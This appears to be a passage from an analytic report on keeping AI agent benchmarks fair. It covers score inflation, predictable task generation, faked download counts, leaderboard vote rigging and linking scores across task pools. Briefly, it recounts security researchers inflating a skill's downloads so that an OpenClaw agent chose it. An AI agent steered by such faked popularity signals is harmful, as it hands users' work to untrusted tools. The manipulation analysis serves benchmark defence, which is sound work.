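Hiding the task mix would mostly hurt developers with few users. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Chatbot Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Companies with that much data already know what people ask for, and publishing the mix gives other developers a rough idea of it.

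Still, a public mix lets scores rise faster than ability, which Daniel Koretz, an American researcher who studies educational testing, calls score inflation. In Education Week (2008), he argued that inflation requires a test to be somewhat predictable in its content, format, style or scoring, and that tests usually are. Teachers can then move time from untested to tested material, which he calls reallocation. They can also coach pupils in tricks that suit the test, such as eliminating wrong answers in multiple choice. According to Tes, a British education magazine, coaching inflates scores if pupils would do worse once the details of the test changed.

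Shifting effort toward tested tasks can inflate a score even if every tested task is useful. Suppose a job consists of ten equally important kinds of work and a benchmark covers six of them. A developer tunes its agent to those six, raising their pass rate from 60% to 75%, and neglects the other four, whose pass rate falls from 60% to 50%. The benchmark score rises by 15 points, but the agent's average over the whole job rises by only 5.

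Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, concluded that matching a test to the curriculum doesn't protect it from score inflation. Some educators argue that teaching to a good test is good teaching, but Koretz replies, in a passage quoted by Education Week (2008), that "Alignment is just reallocation by another name", because the outcome also depends on the importance of what teachers drop. His main example is KIRIS, a Kentucky testing programme that was based on the state's content standards and still produced some of the most serious inflation in the research literature. Matching a benchmark to download counts shouldn't be expected to prevent inflation either.

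*Source of Lake Wobegon*, an article on an education advocacy site, attributes American schools' implausibly high test results in the 1980s to cheating by educators rather than test preparation. It calls the evidence for Koretz's explanation thin, partly because a central study used an unnamed school district and unnamed tests. Keeping questions secret would prevent inflated scores if cheating was the only cause, but secrecy is not sufficient for AI models, at least, since practice on other multiple-choice questions was enough to raise older models' MMLU scores.

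### Could a developer build the next release early?

On the Claw-Eval-Live website, Li and colleagues claim that their procedure is reproducible: "Same scripts + same signal snapshot → same task set". They present this as a virtue because anyone can rerun the process and verify the result. But the download counts are published daily, so a developer could take its own snapshot shortly before the operator does, generate the tasks and train on them before the release.

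The early steps are easy to predict. The scripts group skills into 33 workflow patterns and six families, and the family weights follow from the counts. The website also has a table, labelled illustrative, that projects the next quarter's mix. In it, workspace repair grows from 27.4% to 29.0%, and every other family changes by less than one percentage point. A developer that had practised for the current mix would hardly need to adjust.

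Actual demand may change faster. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the number of skills on ClawHub nearly doubled in 91 days, from 33,399 in March 2026 to 65,175 in June. But a developer can watch those changes as easily as the benchmark operator can.

The next step is harder to reproduce. A language model helped turn 24 seeds into 178 candidate tasks. Language models normally generate text partly at random, so two runs from the same seed could produce different companies, files, figures and traps. Even with the randomness switched off, a model update or different hardware can change the text. The developer would need the same model, settings and random numbers to get the same tasks.

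Selection adds more uncertainty because it depends on five pilot models' scores, which vary from run to run. But it offers little protection because it only removes tasks. A developer that could reproduce all 178 candidates could train on every one, and 59% would appear in the release. If it could not predict the selection, it would only waste some practice on the other 73.

Whether developers can predict the release therefore depends on whether the language model's output varies between runs. If the website's claim is literally true, developers can build the release before it comes out. If the output varies, they can't, but outsiders also can't verify the release by rerunning the scripts. The operator could save the candidates and publish them afterwards, so that outsiders could at least check the selection.

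A developer can benefit from training on similar tasks without having the exact ones. *Dressage Claw*, a public dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains synthetic agent tasks labelled "claw_eval_synthesis". In one, the agent has to find out whether a product demonstration can go ahead and, only if certain conditions hold, book a preparation meeting. It has to consult contacts, a calendar and financial records, much as it would in Claw-Eval-Live's office tasks. The label doesn't show whether any developer has trained on the set, but practice material of this kind is already publicly available.

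### A secret seed, committed in advance

An operator can keep its procedure public and still make the tasks unpredictable by adding a secret random number, called a random seed (unrelated to the task seeds above). The number determines which patterns, details and candidates the scripts choose. The operator commits to the number first with a hash function, so that it can later prove it didn't pick a convenient one after seeing the results. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse or to match with a different text.

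The procedure could work like this:

1. Before the snapshot, the operator generates a long random number and publishes its fingerprint, along with the scripts and the version of the language model.
2. It takes the snapshot on an announced date and archives it.
3. It combines the secret number with a public one that nobody could have known in step 1, such as the result of a later lottery draw. The scripts use the combination as their seed.
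4. It saves everything the language model writes and publishes a fingerprint of the finished tasks.
5. When the tasks retire, it publishes the secret number, the saved text and the tasks, and anyone can check them against the fingerprints.

Because demand changes slowly, an operator could try many secret numbers on last month's counts and commit to the one that favours a particular model. The lottery number prevents this. Archiving the snapshot lets others repeat the calculation if the source disappears. While Xiong and Zhang were studying ClawHub, the public repository that held its skill files became inaccessible and the site stopped showing the text of users' comments.

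A secret seed is useful only if it chooses among far more tasks than a developer can make. If it merely picked 105 of 178 known candidates, the developer could train on all 178. Suppose instead that the procedure can produce M different tasks, all equally likely, and that a developer runs it G times with its own seeds. The share of the release that the developer has already made is on average

1 − (1 − 1/M)ᴳ.

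With M = 10,000, that is about 10% after 1,000 attempts, 63% after 10,000 and 99% after 50,000. Generating text takes little compute, so M has to be in the millions to be safe. The tasks also have to differ in what the agent must work out, because a million versions that differ only in the customer's name are effectively one task.

The drawback is that outsiders can't rerun the procedure, inspect the graders or object to a faulty task until the tasks retire. Publishing the seed earlier would let developers reconstruct the tasks. OpenAI's audits of public coding tasks showed the value of outside checks, so an operator that gives them up for months should at least let a few independent reviewers see the tasks in confidence. Keeping the seed secret also doesn't hide the mix of tasks, and a developer has the tasks anyway once its model has run on the developer's servers.

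### How many false downloads would it take?

A developer might instead try to change what the benchmark tests. Let s be a family's genuine share of downloads and t the share that the developer wants it to have. If the developer adds false downloads equal to a fraction F of the genuine total, all in that family, the new share is (s + F)/(1 + F). Setting this equal to t gives

F = (t − s)/(1 − t).

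On the Claw-Eval-Live website, communication has a weight of 7%. Raising it to 15% would require false downloads equal to about 9.4% (0.08/0.85) of the genuine total.

We can convert this to a number of downloads using ClawHub's figures for 22 June 2026. Xiong and Zhang counted 62,342,228 downloads in total. The top 1% of skills, about 650, accounted for 21.36% of them, or 13.3 million. Claw-Eval-Live uses only the top 500 skills, which would have had somewhat fewer downloads, so the table uses 13.3 million as an upper estimate. The last column assumes that the operator sets the number of tasks by download share and that the developer's agent has a pass rate 30 percentage points higher in this family than elsewhere.

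| New share, starting from 7% | False downloads needed, as share of genuine total | Number | Rise in the agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3% | 0.4 million | 0.9 points |
| 15% | 9.4% | 1.3 million | 2.4 points |
| 25% | 24% | 3.2 million | 5.4 points |
| 50% | 86% | 11.5 million | 12.9 points |

The gains are small for the effort. A rise of 2.4 points is half the standard error of a 105-task run, and a competitor with the same strength gains as much. The gain would have been even smaller in the April release, where the weights affected only the number of seeds. An increase from 7% to 15% would have given communication about two more of the 24 seeds.

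Counting only the top 500 makes manipulation easier, since the same shift across the whole registry would take 5.9 million false downloads. A second, independent signal would make it harder. If the operator averaged the download share with another measure that stayed at 7%, the developer would have to raise the download share to 23% to reach an average of 15%, which would take false downloads equal to 21% of the genuine total.

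### Documented manipulation of popularity counts

In March 2026, researchers at the security company Silverfort found a flaw that let anyone raise a skill's download count on ClawHub without limit. They published a test skill and moved it to first place in its category by requesting more than 20,000 false downloads, according to Silverfort's *Hijacking trust*. They reported the flaw on 16 March, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it in under 24 hours.

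In the June figures, the top 1% of skills averaged about 20,000 downloads, so a skill with that many would probably have entered the top 500. It would have raised its family's share only from 7% to about 7.1%. But nothing stopped the researchers from requesting more downloads, and the false ones attracted real users. Within six days, people's agents had run the skill about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities. If an operator later removed the false downloads, the genuine ones they had caused would remain. Silverfort sells security products and has an interest in alarming results, though the quick repair supports its account of the flaw.

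GitHub users can star a project, and people often treat the number of stars as a sign of quality. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched records from July 2019 to December 2024 for suspicious patterns. They identified about 6.0 million suspected fake stars in campaigns for 18,617 projects, with a sharp increase in 2024. Most of these stars promoted short-lived malware, and AI projects were among the main beneficiaries of the rest. The stars attracted real attention for less than two months and were a liability after that. False popularity could still distort a benchmark if it lasted until the operator took its snapshot.

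The 6.0 million stars make up less than 2% of the 326 million in the records, so the overall distortion is small. It could still be large in a narrow category where a few projects determine the count.

Votes on model leaderboards seem even easier to distort, at least in simulations. Using about 1.7 million past votes from Chatbot Arena, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that hundreds of false votes could raise a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimated that this would take roughly a thousand votes if the site had no bot protection or other defences. Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which model ranks first.

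These numbers are much smaller than 9.4% because models near each other on a leaderboard often have almost the same rating, so a few votes can reverse their order. A few downloads can't change a task mix that sharply, and shifting it by eight points takes many of them. Votes also determine the ranking directly, while downloads affect only which tasks the agents are given.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tested strategic prompting, voting and model nomination on Arena data and found the rankings vulnerable to all three. Strategic prompting is the closest parallel to inflating demand, because it influences a ranking through what people ask the models. The experiment used a smaller dataset than Arena's full rankings and was not run on the live site. None of these cases involved an attempt to change the task mix of an agent benchmark.

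### When agents shape the demand

The signal can drift without any manipulation. Popular kinds of work have more public examples, tutorials and finished solutions, so models have more to learn from. Shell and terminal skills had over 572,000 downloads on ClawHub, and Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all passed 100% of Claw-Eval-Live's terminal and workspace tasks. But no model passed more than 59.8% of the tasks based on business services. Possible reasons include that terminal work has more training material, that developers have worked on coding for longer, and that these particular terminal and workspace tasks are easier.

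Whatever the reason, following demand closely would have made the benchmark easier. Li and colleagues stress that no model reached 70%. If workspace tasks had made up 27.4% of the release, their demand weight, instead of 17%, and the added tasks had been as easy as the existing ones, Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored

0.274 × 100% + 0.726 × 59.8% = 70.8%

instead of 66.7%.

Agents' abilities also influence what people ask of them. Suppose users need two kinds of work equally often, and agents succeed at the first 80% of the time and at the second 40% of the time. If people delegate work in proportion to how often it succeeds, the first kind makes up two thirds of the requests. A benchmark that follows those requests gives an average score of 66.7%, while one that matched users' needs would give 60%. If developers then concentrate on the first kind, the difference widens, and the second kind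 makes up an even smaller share of the next release.

Agents can also add to the download counts. When the Silverfort researchers asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar work, it chose their test skill and cited the skill's high score, which depended partly on downloads. If many agents choose this way, skills that already have many downloads will gain more, and the counts will be a weaker measure of what people need.

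An operator can partly correct for this by reserving a minimum share of tasks for duties that workers name in a survey like JobBench's, regardless of download numbers.

### When is tuning to demand a good thing?

Much of this tuning may be what customers want, since developers can use public demand to identify work that people need. Koretz's objection is also weaker for agents than for schools. A teacher who spends an extra hour on fractions has one less hour for other topics, whereas a developer can often add training data for one kind of work without removing any for another. Developers' budgets are still limited, so the operator should also check how agents perform on work the benchmark doesn't test.

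The benefit also has to reach customers. The customised Llama 4 that Meta entered on Arena ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies they had seen on the leaderboard. Customers could therefore learn little from the high rank about the model they could use.

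Tuning to demand is therefore a real improvement when the signal reflects work people need, the developer sells the same agent it tested, and the gain persists when the tools, wording and grader change. If any of these conditions fails, Koretz's warning applies. A customer can check the second condition by asking which version was tested. Checking the third requires the operator to keep some tasks whose format developers can't predict.

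Operators can also choose signals that are expensive to fake, but the expense only deters manipulators who can't recover the money. Suppose a benchmark weights task families by paid orders on a freelance site with 100,000 genuine orders at $50 each. Moving a family from 7% to 15% would take about 9,400 false orders, worth $470,000. A developer that placed the orders with its own accounts would get most of that back. If the site kept a 10% commission, the real cost would be about $47,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. Paid orders also leave out people who can't pay.

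## Can scores from different task pools be compared?

An operator that refreshes or rotates its tasks ends up with scores from different tests. Suppose an agent passes 60% of the tasks in the spring pool and 52% in the autumn pool. Any of these could account for the whole drop:

- The autumn tasks are harder.
- The agent had memorised a sixth of the spring tasks and passed all of them, while its pass rate on unfamiliar tasks was 52% both times.
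- The agent passes 80% of terminal tasks and 40% of office tasks, and the operator cut the share of terminal tasks from 50% to 30%.

The raw difference is eight points in every case, so it can't show which explanation is right. It could also be due to chance, since its standard error is about 6.8 points for two pools of 105 tasks. If the operator tests a different agent each season, the agents' abilities may differ too.

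Exam operators face the same problem whenever they use more than one version of a test. They solve it by linking, which places scores from different versions on one scale. Linking requires the versions to have something in common, and the designs listed in the handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) include shared items and shared test-takers.

### Shared tasks

Two groups of candidates can take different versions of a test that share some questions, called anchors. *equate Package Vignette*, the guide to a statistics program, explains that the anchors control for differences in ability between the groups. If the spring and autumn candidates both get 70% of the anchors right, they are about equally able, so a lower autumn average on the other questions means the autumn ones are harder.

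The operator has to use each anchor at least twice, so anchors have time to leak. Suppose the autumn candidates would have got only 66% of the anchors right but had seen some of them online and got 70%. The operator would conclude that the groups were equally able and attribute the whole drop to harder questions. It would then raise every autumn score too much, including those of candidates who hadn't cheated. *Investigating the Impact of Compromised Anchor Items on IRT Equating* (2012) and Akın Arıkan and Cohen's *The Impact of Item Preknowledge on Scaling and Equating* (2023) both simulated this kind of cheating. Akın Arıkan and Cohen note that testing programmes reuse items mainly because new ones are difficult and expensive to create.

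A link can stay accurate even if some of its anchors change in difficulty. According to *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026), a conversion fitted to all the anchors together only requires their overall difficulty to stay stable, so an anchor that has become easier can offset one that has become harder. But leaks generally make questions easier, so their effects don't cancel out.

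In an agent benchmark, reusing an anchor even once may spoil it, because a developer that kept its logs from the spring release already has all the anchors in the autumn release. The operator can choose new anchors for each pair of releases, but every anchor still appears twice. Errors also accumulate across successive links.

### Shared models

The alternative is to give both versions to the same test-takers. People get tired and learn from the first test, and an operator can rarely call back last year's candidates. Li and colleagues point out that language models have no fatigue or practice effects. For ATLAS, their adaptive testing system, they split each question bank into 6 to 50 subsets and estimated the questions' properties separately in each. This gave each subset its own scale, and they aligned the scales using thousands of models that had answered all the questions.

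Their method matches the average and the spread. If the shared models' abilities have mean m and standard deviation s on each scale, an ability θ converts from the new scale to the old one by

θ_old = m_old + (s_old / s_new) × (θ_new − m_new).

ATLAS used recorded answers, whereas the operator of a refreshed benchmark has to run old models on new tasks, and some of those models may no longer be available. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do on their own, revised its agent tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed major changes to the agent program, and some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. Access can also end without much warning, as when *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading by AI, lost access to one hosted model version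 midway.

Rerunning a hosted model also sends the new tasks to its developer. If an operator links two pools by running ten models from six companies on both, all six companies may have the new tasks before the operator tests the first new model. Models with downloadable weights avoid both problems because the operator can keep a copy and run it on its own machines.

These models also need to be about as strong as the ones being tested. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) builds a difficulty scale from a panel of reference models and warns that the scale gives poor estimates for models whose ability falls outside the panel's range.

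### A worked example

Suppose an operator has run two reference models, A and B, on both pools. The operator converts each pass rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because the item response model measures ability and difficulty on that scale.

| Model | Old pool | Log-odds | New pool | Log-odds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.405 | 52% | 0.080 | 0.325 |
| B | 50% | 0 | 41% | −0.364 | 0.364 |

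On average, the new pool is harder by 0.345. A new model then passes 55% of the new pool, which is 0.201 in log-odds. Adding 0.345 gives 0.546, and converting back gives

1 / (1 + exp(−0.546)) = 63%.

The new model's 55% therefore corresponds to about 63% on the old pool. A scored 60% on that pool, so the new model is probably stronger despite its lower raw score.

Adding the average drop of 8.5 percentage points would give nearly the same answer here, but it would turn a score of 95% into 103.5%, whereas the log-odds method gives 96.4%.

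The calculation assumes that the new pool is harder by the same amount, in log-odds, for every model. It also assumes that both pools contain the same mix of work, that the reference models ran with the same agent program, tools and time limits on both, and that neither reference model had memorised tasks from either pool.

Even if all this is true, the result is imprecise. If each pass or fail is treated as an independent draw, then with 105 tasks per pool the 63% has a standard error of about 6.5 points and a 95% interval of about 50% to 75%. Ten reference models would cut the standard error to about 5.0 points. Adding more would hardly reduce it further, because the new model's own score has a standard error of 4.6 points.

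### When a reference model has memorised the old pool

Suppose the two pools are equally hard, and A and B did better on the old one only because they had memorised some of its tasks. Without memorised tasks, the new model would score 55% on the old pool too. The operator would still calculate 63% by wrongly attributing A and B's lower scores on the new pool to harder tasks. Every later model's score would be inflated in the same way, and progress would look faster than it was.

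One contaminated reference model can noticeably distort a converted score. If memorisation had raised A's old score to 68%, A's difference would be 0.674 instead of 0.325, and the new model's converted score would rise from 63% to 67%. The gap between A's difference and B's might make the operator suspicious, but with 105 tasks per pool, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

With more reference models, the operator can use the median difference, which one contaminated model in ten would barely move, but this works only if most of the models are clean. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) describes the same problem in tests for people. Without some restriction, such as a trusted anchor, testers can't use the data to separate a difference between groups from a change in how the items work. One solution is to assume that few items have changed. The equivalent assumption for AI models,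 that few reference models are contaminated, fails if most developers trained on the same public tasks. The reference models might then all give nearly the same wrong estimate of the difference between pools.

A safer choice is to use models whose training ended before any of the old tasks became public. These models can't have memorised either pool, but they fall further behind the frontier with every release.

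### When the new pool spreads models out

Two pools can have the same average difficulty and still produce different gaps between the same models' scores. Suppose model C passes 50% of the tasks in each pool, and model D is one unit more able on the log-odds scale. If all the tasks in a pool are equally hard, D passes 73%. If half are two units easier than that and half are two units harder, D passes only 61%. Adding a fixed amount to every score from one pool can't correct for this, because it doesn't change the gap between the models.

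METR's revision shows how large such an effect can be. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, so its set grew from 170 tasks to 228. The estimated horizon of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The ratio between the two horizons therefore grew from 16 to 59.

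METR had also switched evaluation software, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, but METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the new tasks and random noise. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time for horizons fell from 165 days to 131. The two figures use overlapping but not identical sets of models, and METR thinks it likely that the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Someone who compared the two published trends without knowing this could mistake a change of tasks for faster progress.

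Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, fitted a line to the horizons of seven of the models that METR had measured on both versions. On a logarithmic scale, the line's slope was 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A slope of 1 would mean that all horizons had changed by the same factor. At 1.21, a twofold difference between two models' horizons on the old version becomes about a 2.3-fold difference on the new version.

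Seven models are too few to estimate a slope well. Costa calculates that an operator would need about 31 shared models for an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by 10%, assuming the same noise and spread of scores. Reference models with a wider range of abilities would reduce that number.

The choice of scale also affects the comparison. For six models tested on both MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, Costa found a slope of 0.98 in log-odds and 1.31 in percentages. This supports using log-odds, though MMLU-Pro also differs from MMLU in content and answer options.

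With enough data, an operator can estimate a separate slope for each pool. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this for 38 benchmarks and 179 models, using the two-parameter item response formula with a whole benchmark in place of a single item. Only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores were available, but models tested on several benchmarks linked those benchmarks to one another. An operator could treat each release as a separate benchmark in the same way, without having to test any model on every release.

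The formula gives each model a single number for capability, which doesn't always fit. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. A link based mainly on models with uneven strengths like these would be wrong for other models. Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them yet. A new release of hard tasks would have the same problem.

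### Adding new tasks to an existing scale

An operator can also keep its old scale and fit new tasks into it. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains*, use a method from exams called fixed-parameter calibration:

1. Reference models answer the first set of questions, and the program estimates each question's properties.
2. The program groups similar questions and picks one from each group as an anchor.
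3. When a new set arrives, the program estimates its questions' properties from reference models' answers while holding those of the old anchors fixed.
4. A new model answers only the anchors from all the sets, and the program predicts its full scores.

Since the old values never change, earlier models don't need to be retested. With 100 anchors per set, the predictions were within 2 to 3 percentage points of the full scores on average. On six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.94, compared with 0.91 for averaging a random sample of 100 questions.

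This method has two serious drawbacks for a private agent benchmark. Every new model gets the same anchors, so the anchors' exposure rate is 1, and a developer could train on them after one run. The method also needed about 100 reference models to be reliable on the Leaderboard benchmarks, and 25 gave unstable results. The experiment introduced the sets in random order, so it doesn't show how well old anchors work for later generations of models.

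For models released after those used for calibration, ATLAS's average error in estimating ability on ARC rose from 0.084 to 0.126 at the strictest stopping level and from 0.117 to 0.162 at the loosest. When Li and colleagues instead left the Mixtral family out of calibration, the error at the strictest level was only 0.091, so release date seems to matter more than an unfamiliar design. The error in the predicted ARC score rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points in both tests. An error of that size is tolerable for a rough comparison, but it could reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

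*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. Its developers change it continually and test it on 519 questions, which takes about three hours. The researchers used 287 test runs from the first four weeks to choose smaller sets of questions, then checked these sets against 287 later runs. A fixed set of 200 questions, spread evenly over the range of difficulty, estimated the full score with an average error of 1.40 points, compared with 1.79 for random sets and 1.03 for the best adaptive method.

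The fixed set worked almost as well on five other families of agents, with an error of 1.47 points. This suggests that questions hard for one agent tend to be hard for others, which is necessary for linking scores through shared models. But the runs covered only 52 days, and the 519 questions stayed the same. She and Lin recommend recalibrating after any significant change to the models, prompts or tools, and occasionally running the full benchmark as a check.

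### Versioned releases

Some operators avoid linking by comparing scores only within a release. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for agents that operate computers and phones. Its developers plan to release it in waves of 300 tasks, each harder than the last, and to report every result with its version number. Comparisons within a version are fair, but the benchmark can't show progress from one version to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 68.5% on the first version. A later model that averages 65% on the second could still be much stronger. To find out, the operator would have to run Claude Opus 5.5, while it is still available, on the second version too.

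Human scores may not show whether one version is harder for agents than another, even if an operator recruits a similar group of testers for each, because people and agents find different tasks hard. Human testers averaged 77.3% on the first version. Three models beat the human average on Linux, while the best model on iPhone tasks was 33.5 points below it. A version that people found 5 points harder might be no harder for agents.

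When a release mostly repairs existing tasks, the operator can update old results instead of estimating a conversion between old and new scores. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* sets out rules for this, modelled on software version numbers.

| Change to a task | Type of version | Old result |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful effect on scores | Patch | Reuse |
| New grader, run separately from the agent | Minor | Regrade the saved output |
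| Significant change to the agent's environment | Major | Run the agent again |

The benchmark's version number changes by as much as the version number of its most heavily changed task, and each leaderboard belongs to one version. Suppose a new version has 100 tasks, of which 70 are unchanged, 15 have a new grader, 10 have a changed environment and 5 are new. Each model on the leaderboard has to attempt only the 10 tasks with a changed environment and the 5 new ones. For 20 models, that is 300 attempts instead of 2,000.

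These rules save little if the operator replaces the whole pool, and they require old models to be available for the reruns. Reusing and regrading also avoid sending the tasks to the developers of the tested models again.

Regrading is less straightforward when the grader is a language model, as it was for parts of Claw-Eval-Live. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, an upgrade within one model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the current grader regularly re-mark a fixed set of examples that also have human marks. The examples don't change, so a shift in their scores must come from the grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends a similar check before using a new version of a grader.

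### When the mix of work changes

If the operator follows a demand signal, what the score measures also changes. For example, two agents might be tested on a benchmark of terminal and office tasks as the share of office tasks rises from 50% to 80%.

| Agent | Terminal tasks | Office tasks | Score at 50:50 | Score at 20:80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 50% | 70% | 58% |
| Y | 60% | 65% | 62.5% | 64% |

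X loses 12 points and Y gains 1.5, reversing their order, even though neither the agents nor the difficulty of either kind of task has changed. The new pool looks much harder with X as the reference model and slightly easier with Y. No single conversion is right for both because the new score measures something different from the old one.

In OS-Omni's published results, the ranking of two models depends on how the tasks are weighted. GPT-6-Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 67.0% to 66.7% if all 300 tasks count equally, but Claude Opus 5.5 leads by 68.5% to 66.1% if each of the six platforms and the group of cross-platform tasks counts equally. There are only 12 cross-platform tasks, compared with 48 for each platform, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved three more of the 12 than GPT-6-Astra did.

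Most quarterly changes in demand are probably much smaller than in the example. The largest in Claw-Eval-Live's illustrative forecast was 1.6 points, for workspace repair. Even if an agent's pass rate in that family were 40 points higher than elsewhere, the agent's overall score would rise by only 0.6 points. But small shifts in the same direction could add up over several years.

An operator can publish results for each task family and calculate two totals from them. A total with the first release's weights shows whether agents are improving at the same mix of work, if the operator also links each family's difficulty across releases. A total with current weights shows how well agents do the work people want now. If agent X's fixed-weight score stays at 70% while its current-weight score falls to 58%, the drop comes only from the change in mix.

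Fixed weights make the total less precise as the task mix moves away from them. If a release of 105 tasks has 21 terminal and 84 office tasks, and an agent passes 60% of each, the 50:50 total has a standard error of 6.0 points instead of 4.8. Results for a single task family are even less precise, with a standard error of about 15 points for ten tasks at the same pass rate. A kind of work that wasn't in the first release has no weight, so the operator eventually has to adopt new weights and publish totals under both the old and new weights for at least one release.

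## How many new tasks would exposure limits require, and when should a task be retired?

An operator that limits exposure needs a large enough pool of tasks to begin with, and it has to make new tasks to replace old ones as developers see them. The number of tasks it needs depends on the length of the test, the number of runs and how soon it retires each task.

### Pool size and replacement rate

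The lower bound n/I on the exposure rate determines how large a pool the operator needs. Li and colleagues had 157 working candidate tasks for Claw-Eval-Live. If they had kept them all and drawn 105 for each run, the highest exposure rate would have been at least 67%. At that run length, a 25% cap requires 420 tasks and a 1% cap requires 10,500. The required pool shrinks in proportion to the run length. With 30 tasks per run, a 25% cap requires 120 tasks, but the standard error of a 60% pass rate rises from 4.8 points to 8.9.

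The replacement rate follows from counting showings. If D developers each make k runs of n tasks in a quarter, the operator has to supply D × k × n showings. A task that it retires after m showings supplies m of them, so the number of new tasks per quarter is

D × k × n / m.

With 13 developers, four runs each and 105 tasks per run, the operator needs 5,460 new tasks a quarter if it uses each task once (m = 1), and 420 if it uses each task 13 times.

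Pool size doesn't appear in the formula. At m = 13, the operator replaces 420 tasks a quarter whether the pool holds 420 tasks or 10,500, though a task lasts three months in the smaller pool and more than six years in the larger one.

Here 13 is also the highest sensible value of m, because a fourteenth showing would go to a developer that already has the task. The minimum of 420 is the number of tasks one developer uses in its four runs, so it stays the same if more developers join.

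A lower m helps only if tasks leak from one developer to the others, for example when someone publishes a transcript. Suppose each showing has a fixed chance of leaking the task to everyone. The table shows what share of tasks would already have leaked when a developer first gets them.

| Showings before retirement (m) | New tasks per quarter | Already leaked, 1% chance per showing | Already leaked, 5% chance per showing |
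|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,460 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 1,365 | 1.5% | 7.3% |
| 13 | 420 | 5.8% | 25% |

If leaks are rare, using each task only once costs 13 times as much and raises the share of clean tasks by about six percentage points. At a 5% chance of a leak per showing, retiring a task after four showings looks worthwhile if the operator can afford it.

### Can real work supply 420 tasks a quarter?

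RealClawBench helps estimate how many work sessions it takes to produce new tasks, because Lv and colleagues repeated their procedure on a later set of sessions. Of 11,638 sessions with tools available, 3,505 remained after cleaning, 606 passed the quality filters, and 512 had an outcome that a program could check. The final set had 34 tasks, or one for every 342 sessions. At that rate, 420 tasks would take about 144,000 sessions, nearly twice as many as the main release used.

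The researchers could have made more than 34 tasks, because most of the 512 usable sessions never became tasks. For the main release, they kept 281 of the 414 tasks they drafted. At that rate, drafting a task from each of the 512 sessions would have left them with almost 350.

Software can now do most of the task drafting. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns programmers' conversations with coding agents into tasks. It groups the conversations and code changes that served the same goal, rebuilds the software environment, and writes an instruction and hidden tests. The system made 242 tasks from 5,851 recorded sessions. At that rate, 420 tasks would take only about 10,200 sessions.

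But these tasks come from public code, so the original changes are already online. The researchers also made 56 tasks from a company's private records, all from a single project. The system used GPT-5.6 Sol to write the instructions and tests, so if the model ran on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI received the hidden tests. An operator that wants private tasks has to generate them with a model on its own machines.

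### What a task costs to make and check

Expert-written tasks are expensive. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a 150-task coding benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks, with 40 hours of effort per task. At that rate, 420 tasks a quarter would take 16,800 hours, or about 34 people working full time. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost about $1.7 million a quarter.

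AI developers can afford far more than that for practice material. In a post for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments. A benchmark operator may have to compete with these developers for task writers.

Checking new tasks adds to the cost of writing them. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, experts who hadn't written or reviewed the tasks did 96 of them from scratch. They took 1.37 hours per task on average and found a minor problem in 10%. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) estimates that people would need about three hours for each of its web research tasks, so one human attempt at all 110 would cost $4,950 at $15 an hour.

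Automatic generation is much cheaper, even counting rejected attempts. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether simulated agents take account of what others know, reports that each candidate task costs $0.74 to generate. Each accepted task costs $9.70 because the system makes about 13 attempts for every task it keeps.

| Source | What the figure covers | Per task | For 420 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
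| Cognition | Expert effort | 40 hours | 16,800 hours |
| *APEX-Agents* | One independent check by an expert | 1.37 hours | 575 hours |
| *The Hard Part Comes After Search* | One human attempt | $45 | $18,900 |
| Lu and colleagues | Automatic construction and checks | 1.77 machine hours | 743 machine hours |
| *EnactToM* | Automatic construction and checks | $9.70 | $4,074 |

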